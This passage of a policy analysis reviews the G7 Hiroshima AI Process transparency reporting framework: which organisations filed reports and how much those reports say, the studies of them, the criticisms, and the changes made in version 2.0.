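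OpenAI says who did the testing and links to the findings in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models. It doesn't describe the findings in this answer or say which result would have stopped a release. It partly explains what would stop a release in its answer to the first question. A model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before development continues. Most of the detail was already public in the system cards, so the report is mainly useful for gathering it in one place. GPT-4o was almost a year old by then, and OpenAI doesn't say in the answer whether it tested newer models for as long.

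Data Privacy and AI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in two sentences. The firm says it is a consultancy that guides clients through the EU's AI Act and technical standards, and that for testing it refers to tools such as Orthrus, another company's product. The firm does not describe what the tool tests or what counts as a pass. Later, the report's author writes "I'm not a developer" and marks a question about secure testing as not applicable. Asked about watermarks and similar labels, the firm replies, "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?"

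These answers describe what the consultancy recommends to clients and where it needs help, but not the safety of any particular AI system. They are refreshingly frank, and a regulator might find it useful to know that a specialist firm could not find the standards for labelling. But the consultancy has fewer than ten employees, according to Bogen and colleagues' classification, and builds no models. Its report appears on the same list as OpenAI's, in the same format. The list gives only each organisation's name, country, reporting period and publication date, so anyone who wants to compare developers has to open the reports to find out which organisations are developers.

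A large developer's report can also contain very little. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the testing question with one sentence that directs readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and it answers most other questions the same way. This saves Anthropic from writing everything twice, and readers may find more detail there than would fit in the form. But Anthropic can edit those pages at any time, so the OECD's copy does not preserve what the company told the public in April 2025.

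## What the first company reports showed and how the framework was revised

Organisations filed 25 reports under the first version of the framework, all in 2025. Several published totals are lower because they predate some of the reports, according to the publication dates on the OECD's list.

| Count | Reports | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| First publication, spring 2025 | 19 | |
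| OECD analysis, September 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| Bogen and colleagues, late November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
| Launch of version 2.0, May 2026 | 25 | Infosys |

*Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the first 19 reports to April 2025, while Bogen and colleagues date them to the beginning of May. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) states that the September analysis covered 25 reports, but it covered 20. The other five came in between October and December.

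Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues counted, nine were from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. None came from the G7 members Britain, France or Italy. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. Because so few organisations volunteered, and most were large and most were from Japan or the United States, the reports poorly represent the AI industry as a whole.

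### Studies of the first reports

The OECD published its own analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, on 25 September 2025. It describes the practices found in the first 20 reports under each of the questionnaire's seven themes. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms had more advanced methods of evaluation. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public doesn't normally see. Most organisations told users when AI was involved. Watermarks and other technical labels were much rarer, and mostly larger firms were trying them out.

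This is a useful catalogue of what companies report doing, but the OECD drew broader conclusions from it. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Its website summary describes transparency as becoming "a norm, not an exception". Perset and Fialho Esposito had only the companies' own descriptions to work from, and reports from 20 volunteers do not show that transparency is the norm. The OECD was also assessing a project that it runs.

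Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, mainly Japanese companies along with four American ones. In *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, they found that some companies wrote for the OECD and G7 governments, and others for regulators, business customers, the general public or their own staff. Several did not know whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy. Many interviewees thought that people in their own organisations understood the framework poorly.

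The researchers also presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Several participants strongly objected, fearing that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and lead them to write reports for show. The OECD's summary goes further, describing broad agreement against ranking because it could penalise honesty. That is a reasonable worry in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that keeps quiet. But companies have an interest in avoiding scores, and their objection doesn't settle whether scores would be useful to customers or regulators.

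The Tokyo researchers interviewed only organisations that had reported, so they could not explain why others had not. A January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, drew on 24 reports, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people from civil society, major developers and deployers, and the group that had designed the framework. They sought out people who knew little about the framework and organisations that knew it well but had not reported.

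About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The figure therefore can't be generalized to AI companies. It probably overstates awareness, because people who follow AI policy online are more likely than most to have heard of a G7 questionnaire.

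The study also has ties to companies whose reports it examines. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and one author, Joshua Meltzer, had taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services before the study was published. Brookings discloses both facts and states that the donations did not influence the findings. Bogen and colleagues are fairly critical of large developers and so show little sign of favouritism, but their recommendations all assume that reporting stays voluntary.

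### The main criticisms and the replies to them

The reports are hard to compare. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Microsoft's report is 60 pages long and the one from Data Privacy and AI is nine. TELUS Digital's is 43 pages, even though the company marked multiple sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find that one describes how it tests a model while the other describes its committees. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took some other approach.

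The argument for this flexibility is that it let more kinds of organisation take part. The Tokyo researchers note that a broad definition of "advanced AI systems" brought in companies working with small language models and open-weight models. A form designed around OpenAI would have left many of them with little to write. But Bogen and colleagues heard that deciding what to include takes time, and that smaller companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to do it. Participants in the OECD's analysis suggested separate questions for different roles and more structured answers. This would preserve most of the variety without leaving every company to design its own report.

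A more serious criticism is that readers cannot tell how well any of the practices work. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, according to Bogen and colleagues, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail and linked to documents they control. The OECD did not check the substance of any answer.

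Defenders of the framework point to the benefits of preparing a report. Participants told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the companies in the Tokyo interviews valued this as much as the published report. A long list of questions could plausibly expose gaps that nobody had noticed. But the evidence comes from companies that chose to take part, and none of the studies measured their practices before and after reporting. A company can also learn a good deal from writing a report that tells outsiders almost nothing, so the internal benefits don't address the complaint about verification. As a modest remedy, Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place and what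 the auditor found.

Participation was weak even among organisations that knew the framework well. Fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that advised on its drafting had filed a report by late November 2025. Three of the members were not companies and may have had little to report, but Meta and Mistral AI were also members and had not filed. Bogen and colleagues found that most developers and deployers in the HAIP Partners Community had reported, but this group of 27 companies and international organisations helps to promote the process, so its members were the most likely to take part. The researchers suggest that governments and large buyers could give companies a stronger reason to report by taking good reports into account in procurement and funding.

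Other organisations could not report at all. The G7's HAIP Friends Group, which supports the process, has 57 countries and one region as members. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 of those countries were ineligible: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus may qualify through the European Union, which would leave ten. The rule has some logic, because a government can make its companies eligible by adhering to the OECD AI Principles, but it is odd for the G7 to recruit Indonesia as a supporter and exclude its companies.

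Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, supported the framework from the start. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), published a day before the first deadline, called the framework "a promising potential tool for driving coherent global AI governance". Business at OECD expected a common format to make companies' measures easier to compare and to help firms that operate under several countries' rules. It also stressed that reporting was voluntary, "at the discretion of individual organizations", and that the framework was for developers of the most advanced systems. The OECD has kept reporting voluntary but has steadily extended the framework beyond those developers.

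### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) presents it as a simpler form meant especially for small and medium-sized companies. GPAI's ministers also listed work on the framework's accessibility, usability, scope and participation among the partnership's key projects.

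Organisations completing the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now begin by stating whether they develop models, develop applications, deploy systems or do something else. The OECD marks each question with the roles it is meant for. Most questions have tick boxes followed by space for an explanation, and organisations can name the tools and metrics they use. The form has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, but many have several parts, and the one on cybersecurity has five. The new form may therefore be easier to complete without being much shorter.

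The OECD also filled some gaps in the first version. It now asks organisations how they set the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a term it had left undefined. Those without formal thresholds can describe how they make such decisions instead. The first question now includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which were missing from the first questionnaire, as examples alongside cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. These examples share a single box, so a developer with safeguards against biological misuse but none against hacking would tick the same box as a developer with both.

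A new question on AI agents has organisations that build or use them report whether they restrict what an agent can do, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor its behaviour and log what it does. Companies can easily admit a gap by choosing "Not currently implemented". Another new question, based on commitments made in New Delhi in 2026, is about publishing statistics on how people use AI.

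These changes largely address the complaint about comparability but do much less to make companies provide evidence for their claims. A company can name a metric without giving a result, and one that spent an afternoon on red-teaming can tick the same box as one that spent six months. The OECD still does not verify what organisations submit. Readers can search the reports on its website by keyword, country and reporting period, but not by an organisation's role or size, although organisations now state their role on the form.

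### The reports filed under version 2.0

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports under the new version, ten more than in the whole first round. Ten came from France, which had none in the first round. Japan had eight, the United States seven, Canada four and South Korea two, with one each from Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania. The French participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelancing platform Malt. France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris probably explain much of the French participation.

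At least 15 of the 25 first-round organisations filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Google probably did too. Nine had not, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, and their reports were by then more than a year old. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new form, but only about 20 had done so. Mistral AI was among those that had not. The OECD originally set a 1 September deadline for reports to be included in its next analysis, but now plans to use those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

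The tick-boxes have made some basic counts possible. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) examines the 31 reports submitted between June and September and finds that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks that agents pose. Eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to things such as the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the systems it connects to. One of these eight organisations has fewer than ten employees.

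The count also shows that six organisations work with agents but report no specific practice for identifying the risks agents pose. Under the first version, a researcher would have had to read every report to learn this, and might still not have known whether a company lacked the practice or had just not mentioned it. The new figures are still self-reported, and they do not show whether any of the safeguards have stopped an agent from causing harm.

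### The missing link between risks and safeguards

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) say that version 2.0 has better questions, but that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they face or which measures address each risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any specific risk.

Organisations answering the OECD's questionnaire can describe situations in which their systems might pose an intolerable risk, but they do not have to. The OECD has them list their safeguards by stage of development, from planning to operation, rather than by the danger each one is meant to reduce. A reader could learn that a company filters its data, tests its models and monitors them after release, and still not know whether any of this is aimed at fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

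Saeri and colleagues found some evidence that companies leave out important risks when they can choose what to report. They checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the top 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none of the risks, and 71 reported some safeguards but rarely tied them to a particular risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time, and most of the 200 companies are not AI developers. The study therefore supports the case for a more direct question but does not measure the quality of the Hiroshima reports.

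Some leading developers already publish part of what is missing. Microsoft's safety framework names the dangerous capabilities it tracks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 75 per cent for its external reporting on risks. Microsoft could therefore answer a question about specific risks with little extra work, and the question would reveal more about companies that have never published such a list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, and on others that depend on their sector and their role in AI. A school would then not have to provide the same assessment as a frontier developer.

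Binding laws go further than the Hiroshima framework in some respects and less far in others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Saeri and colleagues note that these incident reports go to a state agency and are not public. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Hiroshima reports are public in full, cover a wider range of practices and can come from companies that do not develop frontier models. But filing is voluntary, and companies face no fine for false answers. The reports probably add least to what is known about developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish a lot about safety and have legal duties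 in California. They are more useful for learning about smaller developers and companies that only deploy AI, which outsiders otherwise know much less about.
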